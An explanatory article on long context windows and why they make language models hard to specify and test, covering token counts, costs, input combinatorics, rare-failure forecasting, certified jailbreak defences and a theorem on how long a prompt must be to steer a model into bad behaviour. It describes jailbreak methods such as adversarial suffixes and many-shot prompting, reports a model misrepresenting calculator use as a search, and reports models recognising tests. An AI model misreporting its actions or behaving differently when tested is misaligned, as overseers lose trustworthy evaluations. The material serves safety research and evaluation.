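# Long context windows and the limits they set on specifying and testing language models

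## What is a context window, and what fills it?

A large language model takes in a sequence of text and computes a likely continuation, piece by piece. Its context window is the most text and other data it can take into account at once, including its own replies. Text outside the window has no effect on the next reply. Anthropic's *Understanding usage and length limits*, a guide for users of its Claude models, compares the window to working memory. In early 2023, the window of the model behind OpenAI's chatbot ChatGPT held a handful of pages. The leading models of late 2026 accept well over a thousand.

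Window size matters for safety because the people who build or regulate a model have to say in advance how it will behave. A model with a longer window accepts many more possible inputs, far more than anyone could test, and its behaviour can change with input length alone. This is why there is interest in capping length as an operational bound, which is a stated limit on a system's inputs, actions or resources that its developer can show is kept.

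### Tokens, pages and books

Before a language model receives text, software splits it into a list of tokens, a process called tokenization. Google's *Understand and count tokens* explains that a token can be a single character such as "z" or a whole word such as "cat", and that long words break into several tokens. The set of all tokens a model uses is its vocabulary. For its Gemini models, Google estimates that a token is about four characters and that 100 tokens are about 60 to 80 English words. Program code, heavy punctuation and languages other than English need more tokens for the same number of words, according to AI Toolbox's *ChatGPT Context Window and Token Limits by Plan (2026)* (2026), a guide from a firm that makes browser extensions for chatbots.

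Estimates of the number of tokens in a page range from about 400 to 1,000. Anthropic's *How large is the context window on paid Claude plans?* equates 200,000 tokens with about 500 pages, or 400 tokens a page. *Users say Gemini starts forgetting long before it's supposed to* (Simons, 2026) reports that Google equates a million tokens with 1,500 pages, or about 670 tokens a page. Alderson's *Why Claude's new 1M context length is a big deal* uses 500 to 1,000. By OpenAI's rule of 75 words per 100 tokens, a novel of 80,000 to 100,000 words is about 105,000 to 135,000 tokens, so a million-token window holds seven to nine novels of that length.

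The token count of code is harder to estimate. Google equates a million tokens with 30,000 lines, or about 33 tokens a line. The start-up Magic, in a passage quoted by Willison (2024), equates 100 million tokens with 10 million lines, or ten tokens a line. A repository of 100,000 lines could therefore take one million tokens or more than three million, and the only way to tell whether it fits is to run the tokenizer on it. Images also take up space in the window. Anthropic's *What is the maximum prompt length?* equates 100 images with 200,000 tokens, or about 2,000 each.

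### How a conversation fills the window

In a chat, the model carries nothing over from one reply to the next. Each time the user sends a message, the chat software sends the model the whole conversation so far, starting with the developer's instructions and ending with the new message. One user message and the model's reply to it make up a turn. The software adds each reply to the conversation, so from the second turn on, the model's input includes its own earlier replies.

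The total number of tokens a model processes grows much faster than the conversation, because the input at each turn includes all the earlier turns. If each turn adds 500 tokens, the input at the hundredth turn is about 50,000 tokens, but the inputs for all hundred turns add up to roughly 2.5 million.

The record of the conversation is ordinary text that a programmer who calls the model directly can change, so an "earlier reply" in the input may not be something the model wrote. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.1* lists, among the changes from the previous model, that editing earlier turns makes the stored reasoning attached to them unusable. In November 2026, OpenAI also changed how its interface preserves reasoning when someone edits the start of a conversation, according to TrustList's *GPT-6.2 Astra* (2026), an entry in a software directory.

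The context window holds much more than the user's messages. The developer's standing instructions, usually called the system prompt, come first, and users of a chat product normally don't see them. Attached files go in as text or images. When a model can use tools, such as a web search or a program that runs code, the tool descriptions take up tokens before any tool is used, and each result takes up more. Anthropic warns its customers that tools and connectors are "token-intensive". Many current models also write out intermediate reasoning before they answer. TrustList's *Gemini 4 Neon* (2026) notes that Google bills this reasoning as output. The window may already be half full when a user has typed only three short questions.

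The model's reply also takes up space in the window. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the technical description of a model from September 2026, lists a window of 1,050,000 tokens, of which at most 922,000 can be input and 128,000 output.

Developers handle a full window in different ways. AI Toolbox reports that ChatGPT usually drops the earliest messages silently, leaving them on the user's screen but no longer sending them to the model, and that it sometimes ends the conversation with a notice instead. Claude's chat product replaces older messages with a summary, a technique called compaction.

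### From four thousand tokens to a million

GPT-3.5, the model behind the first ChatGPT, had a window of 4,096 tokens, which is four to eight pages by Alderson's rule. Most of the growth since then came within about a year. According to the newsletter and podcast Latent Space, Claude's 100,000-token window was still the longest on offer in October 2023. OpenAI released a model with a 128,000-token window on 6 November, and Anthropic went to 200,000 on 21 November. Google announced Gemini 1.5 on 15 February 2024. Willison (2024) noted that day in *Our next-generation model* that it offered 128,000 tokens for general use and a million in a limited preview, with promising research results at 10 million. A million tokens is about 250 times GPT-3.5's window. Google announced a two-million-token version in May.

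Since then the largest developers have mostly made the million-token window more widely available rather than longer, though not every new model has had one. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 accepted 1,047,576 tokens in 2025, but GPT-5, released later that year, accepted 400,000. Anthropic brought a million-token window to Claude Sonnet 4 in 2025. On 13 March 2026 it made that length generally available for two newer models, at the same price per token as short inputs. Willison recorded this with some surprise in *20 posts tagged "long-context"*.

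The newest models have context windows of about a million tokens. Anthropic lists a million for Claude Fable 5.2. GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI released on 17 November 2026, has the same 1,050,000-token window as its predecessor, according to TrustList. AI Toolbox's *Gemini context window token limits 2026* (2026) gives 1,048,576 for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon, and Free Press Journal's *Google Launches Gemini 4 Neon Mid-Tier AI Model* (2026) reports a million for the cheaper Neon. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.6 Flash* (2026) gives a window of up to a million tokens for that slightly older model, and text, images, audio and video can all fill it.

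Smaller companies have gone further. In July 2026, Refiant launched a model with a 10-million-token window, which the company says is among the largest ever available to the public. Subquadratic, an American start-up, released one with a four-million-token window on 2 December. SiliconANGLE's *Refiant goes where rivals only promised with a 10 million-token AI model* (2026) reports that most leading models handle no more than a few hundred thousand tokens before their performance degrades. The length up to which a model still works well is its effective context, which is often shorter than the advertised window.

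A chat product may give its users a much smaller context window than the underlying model supports. The million-token figures for OpenAI's models apply to the API, an interface that lets programmers' own software send text directly to a model. In ChatGPT, the window depends on the subscription and on whether the user picks a fast model or a reasoning model. The ChatGPT figures below are OpenAI's, as AI Toolbox read them on 9 September 2026. The Gemini app figures are from Google, and AI Toolbox reports that they still hold for the Gemini 4 models.

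| Service | Plan or model | Window in tokens |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | Free | 27,000 |
| ChatGPT | Plus | 54,000 (fast), 256,000 (reasoning) |
| ChatGPT | Pro | 128,000 (fast), 400,000 (reasoning) |
| Gemini app | No paid plan | 32,000 |
| Gemini app | AI Plus | 128,000 |
| Gemini app | AI Pro, AI Ultra | 1,000,000 |
| Claude chat | Paid plans, Fable 5 | 500,000 |
| Claude chat | Paid plans, Fable 5.2 | 1,000,000 |

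OpenAI's help material shows the same gap for an earlier model, GPT-5.5. The model accepts 1,050,000 tokens through the API, but for the company's business product, *ChatGPT Enterprise and Edu models limits* lists 128,000 for the fast version and 196,000 for the reasoning version. The published figure for a chat product is also open to dispute. Simons describes complaints in June 2026 from paying Gemini users whose chats seemed to lose track of earlier material long before a million tokens. A few complaints prove little about the cause, but they show how hard it is for an outsider to establish what window a product applies.

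### Why length is expensive, and why it became affordable

Most language models use an operation called attention. To compute each new token, the model compares it with every earlier token and gives more weight to the relevant ones. An input of *n* tokens requires about *n*²/2 comparisons in each of the model's many layers, so doubling the input's length roughly quadruples the number of comparisons. Going from 4,096 tokens to 1,048,576 multiplies it by roughly 65,000.

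Long contexts also need a lot of memory. To avoid reprocessing the whole text for every new token, the model stores a set of numbers for each token it has already processed. This store, called the key-value cache, grows in proportion to the length of the text. Magic calculated that Llama 3.1 405B, a large model that Meta released in 2024, would need 638 of Nvidia's H100 chips per user just to hold the cache for 100 million tokens. At that rate, a million tokens would need six or seven chips per user. Google called the full million "computationally intensive" in *What is a long context window?*, written when Gemini 1.5 was new.

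Engineers have worked to reduce both demands. One method restricts most of the comparing to nearby text. The technical primer *Gemma 4* describes how Google's open model of that name alternates layers that attend only to a sliding stretch of recent tokens with layers that attend to everything. Another method is sparse attention, in which the model compares each token with only a selection of the others. Subquadratic's *Introducing SubQ Savant, an Ultra-Long Context Reasoning Model* (2026) reports that the company's model begins to answer after about 10 seconds on a million tokens and 45 seconds on four million. That is 4.4 times as long for four times the text, whereas purely quadratic growth would have made it 16 times as long.

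For ordinary chats and long-running tasks, the main saving comes from prompt caching. Since each request repeats the previous one and adds a little at the end, the provider can store the computation for the repeated part and reuse it. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* lists a price of $8 per million tokens for fresh input and $0.20 for input read from the cache, so a history of 900,000 tokens costs $7.20 to process the first time and $0.18 at each later turn. OpenAI gives a smaller discount for GPT-6.2 Astra, from $8 to $0.40, and doubles both prices for any request above 272,000 input tokens. Very long inputs still cost more than short ones, but the difference no longer keeps people from using them.

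### What a model learns from its input, and what it refuses

Developers train a model by adjusting its weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output. The weights normally stay fixed after release, but the model can still learn a task or a pattern from examples in its input. This is called in-context learning, and each worked example is called a shot. Google's best-known demonstration used Kalamang, a language with fewer than 200 speakers. Gemini 1.5 Pro could not translate into Kalamang from a request alone. With a grammar manual and some example sentences in its context window, and no change to its weights, it learned to translate from English into Kalamang about as well as a person working from the same material.

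Safety training teaches a model which requests to decline and which limits to observe. A refusal is a reply in which the model declines a request, such as one for help with a weapon. According to the launch post *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI trained that model to respect safety and security boundaries, made it more resistant to attempts to get around them, and added automatic checks that block harmful answers.

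A jailbreak is an input that makes a model do what its safety training taught it to refuse. Some jailbreaks work for only one question, while a universal jailbreak works for a wide range of them. When Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it described a second line of defence that uses classifiers, separate AI systems that look for misuse and stop the main model from answering. Outside testers in a bug bounty spent more than 1,000 hours without finding a universal jailbreak, though the UK's AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a short trial. Anthropic still thought it "likely impossible" to rule out universal jailbreaks completely, so it aimed to make them slow and costly enough to catch before anyone used them at scale.

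In-context learning and safety training can have opposite effects on a model's behavior. The developer finishes safety training before release, but the user supplies examples afterwards, and a context window large enough for a grammar manual can also hold a long series of examples teaching the model to do something the developer never wanted it to do.

### In what sense length is unbounded

Every model has a finite context window and can process no more than the window holds at any single step. No natural limit on the size of windows has appeared so far, and the obstacles at each stage have been cost and quality. By August 2024, Magic had trained a model for 100 million tokens, or about 750 novels. Work can also continue beyond the window. Anthropic says that summarising lets Claude chats "continue indefinitely in most cases", and that Fable 5 keeps its focus over millions of tokens in long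 tasks, helped by notes it writes for itself. The payments company Stripe reported that Fable 5 had carried out a change across a codebase of 50 million lines in a day. At ten tokens a line, that codebase is 500 million tokens long, hundreds of times what the model can hold at once.

The lower limits that people meet in practice are mostly set for commercial reasons. OpenAI limits free ChatGPT accounts to 27,000 tokens, but the model behind them, GPT-5.6 Luna, accepts nearly forty times as many through the API.

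## How many inputs does a long window allow, and what can testing say about them?

A model's vocabulary and window are both finite, so the number of texts it can receive is finite too. Let *T* be the number of tokens in the vocabulary and *K* the number that fit in the window. There are *T* possible inputs of one token, *T*^2 of two tokens, and *T*^*K* that fill the window completely. The total is

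*T* + *T*^2 + *T*^3 + … + *T*^*K*

Almost all possible inputs fill the whole window, because each extra token multiplies the number of possible texts by *T*, the size of the vocabulary. *Memory as a Markov Matrix* (Pethkar, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) puts the vocabulary of OpenAI's GPT-4 at about 100,000 tokens, or 10^5. With a vocabulary of that size, a window of 4,000 tokens, about as long as the first ChatGPT's, allows about 10^20,000 inputs. A window of a million tokens allows about 10^5,000,000. Written out at 3,000 digits a page, that number would fill more than 1,600 pages.

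Zekri, Odonnat and colleagues (2024) reach the same sum in *Large Language Models as Markov Chains* by treating a language model as a Markov chain, a system that moves at random between states with probabilities that depend only on its current state. The state is the whole text in the model's window, so the chain has one state for every possible input. Each new token moves the model to a new state, and once the window is full, each new token also pushes out the oldest one.

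One can write down the whole chain for a very small model. Zekri and colleagues trained a model with a vocabulary of two tokens and a window of three on a string of 40 zeros and ones. Such a model has 2 + 4 + 8 = 14 possible inputs. They ran it on all 14 and recorded the probability of every move, which gave them a complete description of its behaviour. The same description of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, would need about 10^9,632 probabilities, whereas its training data came to 5 × 10^11 tokens.

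They also prove that every such chain settles into a single long-run pattern, whatever text it starts from, and that a larger window can slow this settling. These results are of little use to a tester, because the long-run pattern describes what a model writes after the original input has dropped out of the window, while safety questions are mostly about what it does when the input is still there.

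### Plausible text, files, images and conversations

Nearly all of those 10^5,000,000 inputs are gibberish that no ordinary user would send. A fairer count includes only the tokens that could plausibly come next at each point, and the average number of these is the effective branching factor. Pethkar and colleagues use this idea to analyze how models learn new words. In their analysis, the amount of data required depends on the branching factor of natural language, not on the exponential growth of the vocabulary. With about ten plausible continuations per token, the count falls to 10^4,000 for a 4,000-token window and 10^1,000,000 for a million tokens. With only two, the counts are still about 10^1,200 and 10^301,000.

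Attackers, however, do send gibberish. *Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting* (Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues, 2023) describes an earlier attack that adds 20 meaningless tokens to the end of a harmful request. There are 10^100 possible endings of that length. The attack succeeded up to 84% of the time, even against models such as GPT-3.5 whose inner workings the attackers could not see.

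Testing every input is therefore impossible even for a short window. A trillion tests would cover every input of two tokens (10^10) but not every input of three (10^15). If only plausible text counts, a trillion tests would cover inputs of up to 12 tokens. No cap on context length that left a model useful would make exhaustive testing possible, since 10^20,000 inputs are as impossible to test as 10^5,000,000. The case for a cap has to rest on something else, such as what only a long input can contain, or how much more it costs to test.

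Attached files also increase the number of possible inputs. A user who attaches 10 documents from a folder of 1,000 can choose and order them in 1,000 × 999 × … × 991 ways, or about 10^30. Order matters because the model reads the files as one sequence, but even ignoring order, there are about 2.6 × 10^23 possible selections. Both figures assume that nobody edits the documents.

Anthropic's *Models overview* lists image input for all the company's current models. A colour image of 1,000 by 1,000 pixels consists of three million numbers, each with 256 possible values, so there are about 10^7,200,000 possible images, more than the number of texts that fit in a million-token window. Most of these images differ in ways nobody would notice, but Kumar and colleagues point out that in computer vision, tiny changes to an image can completely alter a model's output.

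A conversation branches at the model's replies as well as at the user's messages. If the user has ten reasonable things to say at each turn and the model has ten reasonable replies, a 50-turn conversation can go 10^100 ways. A tester can script the user's side but not the model's, because models usually pick their tokens partly at random. After a few turns, the scripted messages may no longer make sense as replies to the model.

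### Why engineers can verify a multiplier

A huge number of inputs does not by itself rule out strong assurance. A 64-bit multiplier, a processor circuit that multiplies two whole numbers, accepts 2^128 pairs of inputs, about 3.4 × 10^38. Checking a billion pairs a second would take about 10^22 years. Engineers can still prove the circuit correct for every pair because they know how it works. The circuit makes shifted copies of one number, one for each 1 in the binary form of the other, and adds them with a grid of small identical adders. A one-bit adder has three input bits and therefore eight cases, few enough to check by hand. A proof then shows that adders wired in this pattern always produce the right product. The effort depends on the size of the design rather than the number of input pairs.

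The number of possible inputs therefore matters only if no comparable argument from structure is available for language models. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, think none is. They come from the field that certifies aircraft controls and nuclear shutdown systems, where assurance rests on near-complete understanding of how a system works. They consider that understanding infeasible for machine learning, because developers arrive at a model's behaviour experimentally, from training examples, and its inner workings are opaque. They call proposals for AI with guaranteed safety speculative. This judgement reflects present knowledge, and if researchers learned to prove properties of a network from its weights, the size of the input space would matter as little as it does for the multiplier.

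Testing also supports stronger predictions when engineers understand the design. Bloomfield and Rushby explain that, with no other information, *n* hours of operation without a failure give only about a 50–50 chance of another *n* hours without one. Commercial aircraft must keep catastrophic failures below about one in a billion hours, which would take around 115,000 years to test. But if engineers have examined the design and are 95% confident that it contains no faults, the same *n* hours support a prediction of another 10*n*. A new aircraft needs perhaps 100,000 failure-free hours in its first year, so 10,000 hours of testing are enough to start with, and experience in service can support each following year. The developer of a language model has no such prior confidence, so the same amount of testing supports only the weaker prediction. Bloomfield and Rushby advise putting as little trust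 as possible in the AI component and surrounding it with simpler parts that engineers can verify.

### What a run without failures shows

Sampling is the main alternative to proof. Suppose a model fails on a fraction *p* of inputs. The chance that *n* independent inputs all pass is (1 − *p*)^*n*. Setting this to 5% and solving for *p* gives roughly 3/*n*. If 10,000 tests produce no failure, the 95% upper limit on the failure rate is about 3 in 10,000. If the true rate were higher, 10,000 tests would produce at least one failure more than 95% of the time.

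This calculation does not depend on the number of possible inputs. Ten thousand random tests are as informative about a space of 10^5,000,000 inputs as about one of a million, which is a serious objection to the idea that a large input space makes a model untestable.

However, this limit still allows many failures when a model is widely used. A model that handles a million conversations a day could fail 300 times daily and stay within the limit. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) puts the daily volume of deployed models in the billions.

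The calculation also holds only for the distribution from which the tests are drawn. *Lumos* (2025) presents a programming language in which the tester writes a program that defines a distribution of prompts. The software draws independent samples from it and calculates confidence limits by the Clopper–Pearson method, which also works when some tests fail. The tester is responsible for making the distribution resemble real use. Bloomfield and Rushby regard even a target of one failure in 1,000 as very demanding to establish by testing alone. The tests have to be a random sample of real use, each result has to be judged correctly, and the future has to resemble the past.

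Language models make all three conditions hard to meet. People find new uses for a model after release, and attackers choose inputs because they cause failures. If one input in 10^15 breaks a model and someone publishes it, its rarity in a random sample no longer protects anyone. A limit measured on short prompts also doesn't carry over to long ones, since how readily a model refuses can change with prompt length.

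A model's replies also vary by chance. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, gave five small open models 313 harmful requests with no jailbreak attached. Each model replied to each request once, always choosing its most likely next token, and then 10,000 times with normal random sampling. Meta's Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the requests on the single try, and at least one harmful answer to 74% of them over the 10,000 tries. The most resistant model, Olmo-3-7B, went from 0.3% to 17.9%. These models are much weaker than the leading ones and probably easier to break, so the percentages may not apply to other models. But testing each prompt once can miss harmful answers from any model that samples its replies at random. Rewording a request, with no intention of tricking the model, could also change the probability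 of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude.

### What long tests cost, and how long today's tests are

Testing with long inputs is expensive. Running 10,000 tests of a million tokens each costs $80,000 for input alone at Anthropic's price of $8 per million input tokens for Claude Fable 5.2. The same run cost $100,000 at the $10 Anthropic charged for Fable 5.1 in September 2026, or $50,000 with the discount for jobs that can wait. The table gives the input cost at the Fable 5.2 price for a range of targets, assuming no test fails.

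| 95% upper limit on the failure rate | Tests needed | Cost at 4,000 tokens each | Cost at a million tokens each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 in 10,000 | 10,000 | $320 | $80,000 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 | $9,600 | $2.4 million |
| 1 in a million | 3 million | $96,000 | $24 million |
| 1 in a billion | 3 billion | $96 million | $24 billion |

Smaller models are cheaper to test. Anthropic charges $2 per million input tokens for Claude Sonnet 5.5 and at least $0.10 for Haiku 5.5, so the first run would cost $20,000 on Sonnet and at least $1,000 on Haiku. But a developer has to test the model it plans to release, and retest it after each significant change.

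A large developer can afford the first row of the table, but finding the material may be harder. Ten thousand inputs of a million tokens each hold as much text as 70,000 to 90,000 novels, and they should resemble what people will put into the window, such as code repositories, case files and the records of week-long tasks. The developer could reuse one long history and vary only the last few lines, which would require less material and cost less, since cached input is a fortieth of the price. But the tests would then share nearly all their content, so the developer would learn a lot about one long input and very little about the rest.

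Published safety tests mostly use short inputs. Angell and colleagues took their 313 requests from StrongREJECT, a standard test set, and their published example is a single sentence asking how to write a deceptive email. Jones and colleagues report that evaluation sets typically contain hundreds to thousands of queries, and their own misuse tests are machine-written questions about dangerous substances.

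OpenAI has used more realistic material. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) took about 1.3 million real ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. They cut each one off after a user's message, had a newer model write the next reply, and used another model to look for misbehaviour. Some of these conversations may be long, but the researchers excluded any with a file attached and all traffic from business customers and the API, where OpenAI offers its million-token windows. In a separate experiment, they replayed about 120,000 sessions between OpenAI employees and Codex, its coding agent. These sessions can involve hundreds of tool calls, so this is probably the closest of these tests to long-context use.

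Outsiders don't have such records. Williams and colleagues tried the public collection WildChat as a substitute, and the estimates they made from it were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for recent OpenAI data. That is accurate enough to be useful for ordinary chat. But WildChat dates from 2023 and 2024, when its volunteers were talking to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, so it can contain little that resembles a million-token session.

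A model may also recognise artificial long inputs as tests and behave differently. When Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to tell tests from real use, it labelled 98.9% to 100% of conventional test records as tests, but only 5.4% of real conversations.

### Forecasting failures too rare to sample

Replaying real conversations gives fairly good estimates of common failures. In OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), the typical estimate was off by a factor of 1.5. The worst error for GPT-5.4 concerned "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while presenting this as a search. Williams and colleagues predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the actual rate was 35.2. Their forecasts for GPT-5.4 were no more accurate overall than assuming that each rate would stay the same as for the previous model. The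 simulation did better where rates changed substantially, which is where developers most need forecasts.

OpenAI does not expect the method to measure anything rarer than one in 200,000 messages. It also covers only one reply at a time. In early experiments, simulating several turns did not noticeably improve the estimates.

Jones and colleagues, most of whom work at Anthropic, developed a way to forecast rarer failures from a small test. They measure the probability that each query produces a bad answer, which they call its elicitation probability, instead of only recording whether it does. A query that never produces a bad answer in a small test may still have a one-in-a-million probability of doing so. They then look at how the highest probability in the sample rises as the sample grows.

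The highest probability expected among *n* queries, *p*, rises in a regular way. As *n* grows, −log *p* falls as a power of *n*, so it shrinks by the same factor each time *n* grows tenfold. Suppose the most dangerous of 100 queries has a probability of one in a million and the most dangerous of 1,000 has one in 10,000. Then −log *p* falls by a third, from 13.8 to 9.2. Another fall of a third gives 6.1 at 10,000 queries, or a probability of about 1 in 500, and the next gives 4.1 at 100,000 queries, or about 1 in 60. In practice, the researchers fit this power law to the ten highest values in the test set. Its mathematical basis is extreme value theory, a branch of statistics that engineers also use to estimate the highest flood in a century.

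In one comparison, Jones and colleagues used 900 queries to forecast the risk at 90,000, and 86% of their misuse forecasts came within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all their settings, 72% of forecasts for the single most dangerous query were that close. The forecasts underestimated the risk, which is the more dangerous error, 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler statistical method. They simulated deployments up to about a thousand times the size of the test set, far short of the billions of queries a popular model receives.

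The method extrapolates to larger numbers of queries. It assumes that later queries come from the same distribution as the test, and Jones and colleagues did not study what happens when they don't. A forecast based on short questions therefore applies only to more short questions. Forecasting how behavior changes with input length requires a different regularity, such as the power law that researchers have found in many-shot jailbreaking.

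A developer can also make rare events more common and then correct for the change, a technique called importance sampling. Angell and colleagues alter a model's internal activity so that it gives harmful answers more readily. They sample answers from the altered version and weight each harmful one by the probability that the original model would write it, divided by the probability that the altered version would. An answer that is a thousand times likelier in the altered version therefore counts as a thousandth of an answer. With 500 samples they could estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000, and in general they needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than if they had repeatedly sampled the original model. The method requires access to the model's internals, which outside testers of a closed model don't have.

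Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, estimate the probability of a rare behaviour without that access by working in stages. They generate random prompts, keep the fraction that bring the model closest to the bad behaviour, generate variations on those, and repeat. If each stage keeps one prompt in ten, four stages correspond to a probability of one in 10,000. They could make an estimate with as few as 200 queries, including on GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. They studied excessively long and repetitive answers, which waste money but are not dangerous in the usual sense.

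Their prompts are also artificial, made by turning random numbers into strings of tokens supplied by a separate language model. Replacing that model with another substantially changed the estimated probabilities. Eshra and colleagues therefore present their figures as a common measure for comparing models and warn against reading them as rates in real use.

### Defences that come with a proof

A certified defence comes with a proof that it will catch every attack of a certain kind, up to a certain size. Kumar and colleagues designed one called erase-and-check. Suppose an attacker disguises a harmful request by adding up to *d* tokens. The defence deletes tokens from the input in every way that could undo such an addition and passes each shortened version to a filter. One of those versions must be the original request. If the filter recognises that request as harmful, the attack fails, whatever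 tokens were added.

With Llama 2 as the filter, Kumar and colleagues could guarantee detection of 92% of harmful requests. When set to guard against additions of up to 20 tokens at the end, the defence also correctly passed 97% of harmless requests. With a small classifier trained for the purpose, the figures were 100% and 98%. The guarantee does not cover harmful requests that the filter misses even without added tokens.

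The number of versions to check depends on where the extra tokens can be. If they can only be at the end, the number is about *d*, whatever the length of the input. If they form one block anywhere in an input of *n* tokens, it is about *n* × *d*, and for *k* separate blocks it grows as (*nd*)^*k*. If they can be scattered freely, it grows as *n*^*d*.

Deleting every possible block of up to 20 consecutive tokens and checking what remains takes 80,000 checks for an input of 4,000 tokens and 20 million for an input of a million. Each check reads almost the whole input, so even with a filter as cheap as Haiku 5.5, the short input costs about $32 to check and the long one about $2 million. If the deleted tokens can be scattered, there are about 4 × 10^53 ways to delete 20 tokens from 4,000, and 4 × 10^101 ways to delete 20 from a million. Longer inputs also produce more false alarms. A filter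 that raises a false alarm once in a million checks would raise about 20 on a harmless million-token input, and a single alarm is enough to block it.

Long windows pose a bigger problem, because an attacker has no reason to stop at 20 tokens. The proof covers only additions of up to *d* tokens, and a million-token window has room for an addition of hundreds of thousands.

Other certified defences add random noise to the input many times and combine the results, which works well for images. *Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment* (2026) explains that this method does not transfer directly to text, because one can add a small amount of noise to a pixel's brightness but not to a word. The framework instead hides randomly chosen parts of the input from the model's attention.

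SmoothLLM, an earlier defence, changes random characters in several copies of the prompt and combines the model's responses. Its proof assumes that an attack always fails once a certain number of characters have changed. *Towards Realistic Guarantees* (2025) tested this on two kinds of attack and found that their success rate falls exponentially as more characters change, rather than dropping abruptly to zero. The paper therefore uses a weaker assumption, that the attack fails with at least a certain probability. The resulting guarantee is also a probability, and it depends on measurements of known attacks.

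Such guarantees weaken further over a conversation. If a defence holds with a probability of at least 99% at each turn, the simplest bound for a whole conversation multiplies these probabilities, which gives about 90% after ten turns and 37% after a hundred. *Certified Multi-Turn Robustness for LLM Safety via Compositional Bounds and Safety Persistence* (2026) groups the states of a conversation and tracks how the safety margin changes from turn to turn, to seek a better bound. In experiments on six models, conversations were safer than the certified bounds required. The simple bound uses the per-turn probability for the worst state a conversation can reach, and a long window allows more histories than anyone can examine to find that state.

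## Why would a longer input give more influence over a model's behaviour?

Researchers have two main explanations for why a longer input would change a model's behaviour more than a short one. The statistical explanation is that the text in the window is evidence about what kind of text comes next, and a longer input can hold more evidence. The other is that examples in the input act like a small, temporary round of extra training.

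### A model as a mixture of good and bad

Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, turned the statistical explanation into a theorem. A language model gives a probability to every possible text. They write the model's distribution over texts, P, as a weighted sum of two components:

P = αP₋ + (1 − α)P₊

The component P₋ produces badly behaved text, and the component P₊ produces well-behaved text. They are like two groups of writers in the training data, one abusive and one polite. The weight α is the share of P₋ before the model receives any input, and safety training makes α small.

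An input shifts the balance between the two. If the abusive authors were likelier than the polite ones to write it, the next sentence is likelier to resemble theirs too. Bayes' rule gives the size of the shift. After an input *s*, the odds on the bad component are

α/(1 − α) × P₋(*s*)/P₊(*s*)

Suppose these odds start at one to a million, and each sentence of the input is twice as likely under the bad component as under the good one. After 10 sentences the odds are about one to a thousand, after 20 they are about even, and after 30 they are about a thousand to one in favour of bad behaviour.

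The quantity β measures how easy the two components are to tell apart. For each sentence, Wolf and colleagues divide its probability under the bad component by its probability under the other component, then take the natural logarithm. A sentence that is twice as likely under the bad component gets a value of log 2, or about 0.69. The average of these values over text that the bad component produces must exceed β, however much bad text has come before.

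They also score every sentence from −1 (very bad) to +1 (very good), and assume that the bad component's average score never rises above some negative number γ, whatever the input. The theorem is that there is an input after which the whole model's average score falls below γ + ε, where ε can be as small as one likes. The length of this input is

(1/β)(log 1/α + log 1/ε + log 4)

Length is measured in sentences, not tokens. The first logarithm is the evidence needed to overcome the bad component's small starting weight, the second is the evidence needed to bring the model's behaviour within ε of that component's, and log 4 is a safety margin in the proof.

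This formula guarantees only that at least one such input exists. A second version, for inputs drawn at random from the bad component, replaces 1/β with 2/β. Inputs of that length work with probability at least 1 − δ, provided they are also longer than 4σ²/(β²δ) sentences, where σ² is an upper bound on how much the evidence varies from sentence to sentence.

### A worked example

Take β = 0.1, so that each sentence raises the odds by about 10%, and ε = 0.01.

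| Starting weight α | Sentences for one such input to exist | Sentences for a random bad input to work |
|---|---|---|
| 10^-6 | 198 | 396 |
| 10^-12 | 336 | 672 |

The last column assumes that the condition on σ is the weaker one. If σ equals β and a 90% chance of success is enough, that condition requires only 40 sentences.

If safety training makes the bad behaviour a million times rarer, the prompt needs only 138 more sentences in the first case and 276 more in the second, because each sentence of evidence multiplies the odds of the behaviour, while the training only lowers the odds at the start. At about 25 tokens a sentence, 672 sentences come to 17,000 tokens, which is four times the first ChatGPT's context window but less than 2% of a million-token window.

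The change is also abrupt. When α is 10^-6, the bad component's weight is about 0.015% after 50 sentences, 2% after 100, 50% after 138 and 99.7% after 198, so a tester who stopped at 50 sentences would see almost no sign of the bad component.

A β of 0.1 is only an illustration. For Meta's Llama models and traits such as agreeableness, Wolf and colleagues estimated far higher values of β, between 5 and 20, and put log 1/α between 18 and 30. With ε at 0.01, the first formula then gives a length of one to seven sentences.

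To test this, they fine-tuned a copy of a Llama model on statements expressing the bad side of a trait and used it as a stand-in for the bad component. They then fed its text to Llama 2 13B Chat, a model with safety training. The chat model began behaving badly after about three sentences, and a standard instruction to behave well delayed this by about one sentence. The result depended on how the statements were separated. The attack text used the markers that separate turns in a chat. With plain line breaks instead, the chat model resisted well enough for the researchers to use it as their stand-in for the good component.

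Safety training may also reduce the length given by the first formula, though Wolf and colleagues leave this effect as a conjecture. The estimated β was about five times higher for the safety-trained model than for the same model before that training, perhaps because the training makes bad text more distinct from good. If training cut α from 10^-3 to 10^-12 but raised β from 0.02 to 0.1, the length would fall from 645 sentences to 336, even though the behaviour would be a billion times rarer.

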